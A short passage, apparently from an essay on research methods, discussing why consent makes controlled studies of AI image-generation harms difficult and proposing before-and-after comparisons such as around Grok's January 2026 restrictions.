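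Consent is difficult even in milder cases. Someone in the middle of a crisis can't properly consider a research consent form, so a company would have to ask users in advance, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't. Users also can't consent on behalf of other people. For example, a woman whose photograph is altered by a stranger never agreed to be in the group without the safeguard.

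To study harms like that, researchers will mostly have to rely on changes that companies make for other reasons, and compare the service before and after the change with a similar service that stayed the same. Grok's restrictions in January 2026 were one such opportunity, but xAI had no reliable count of the harmful images made on its own website and app.
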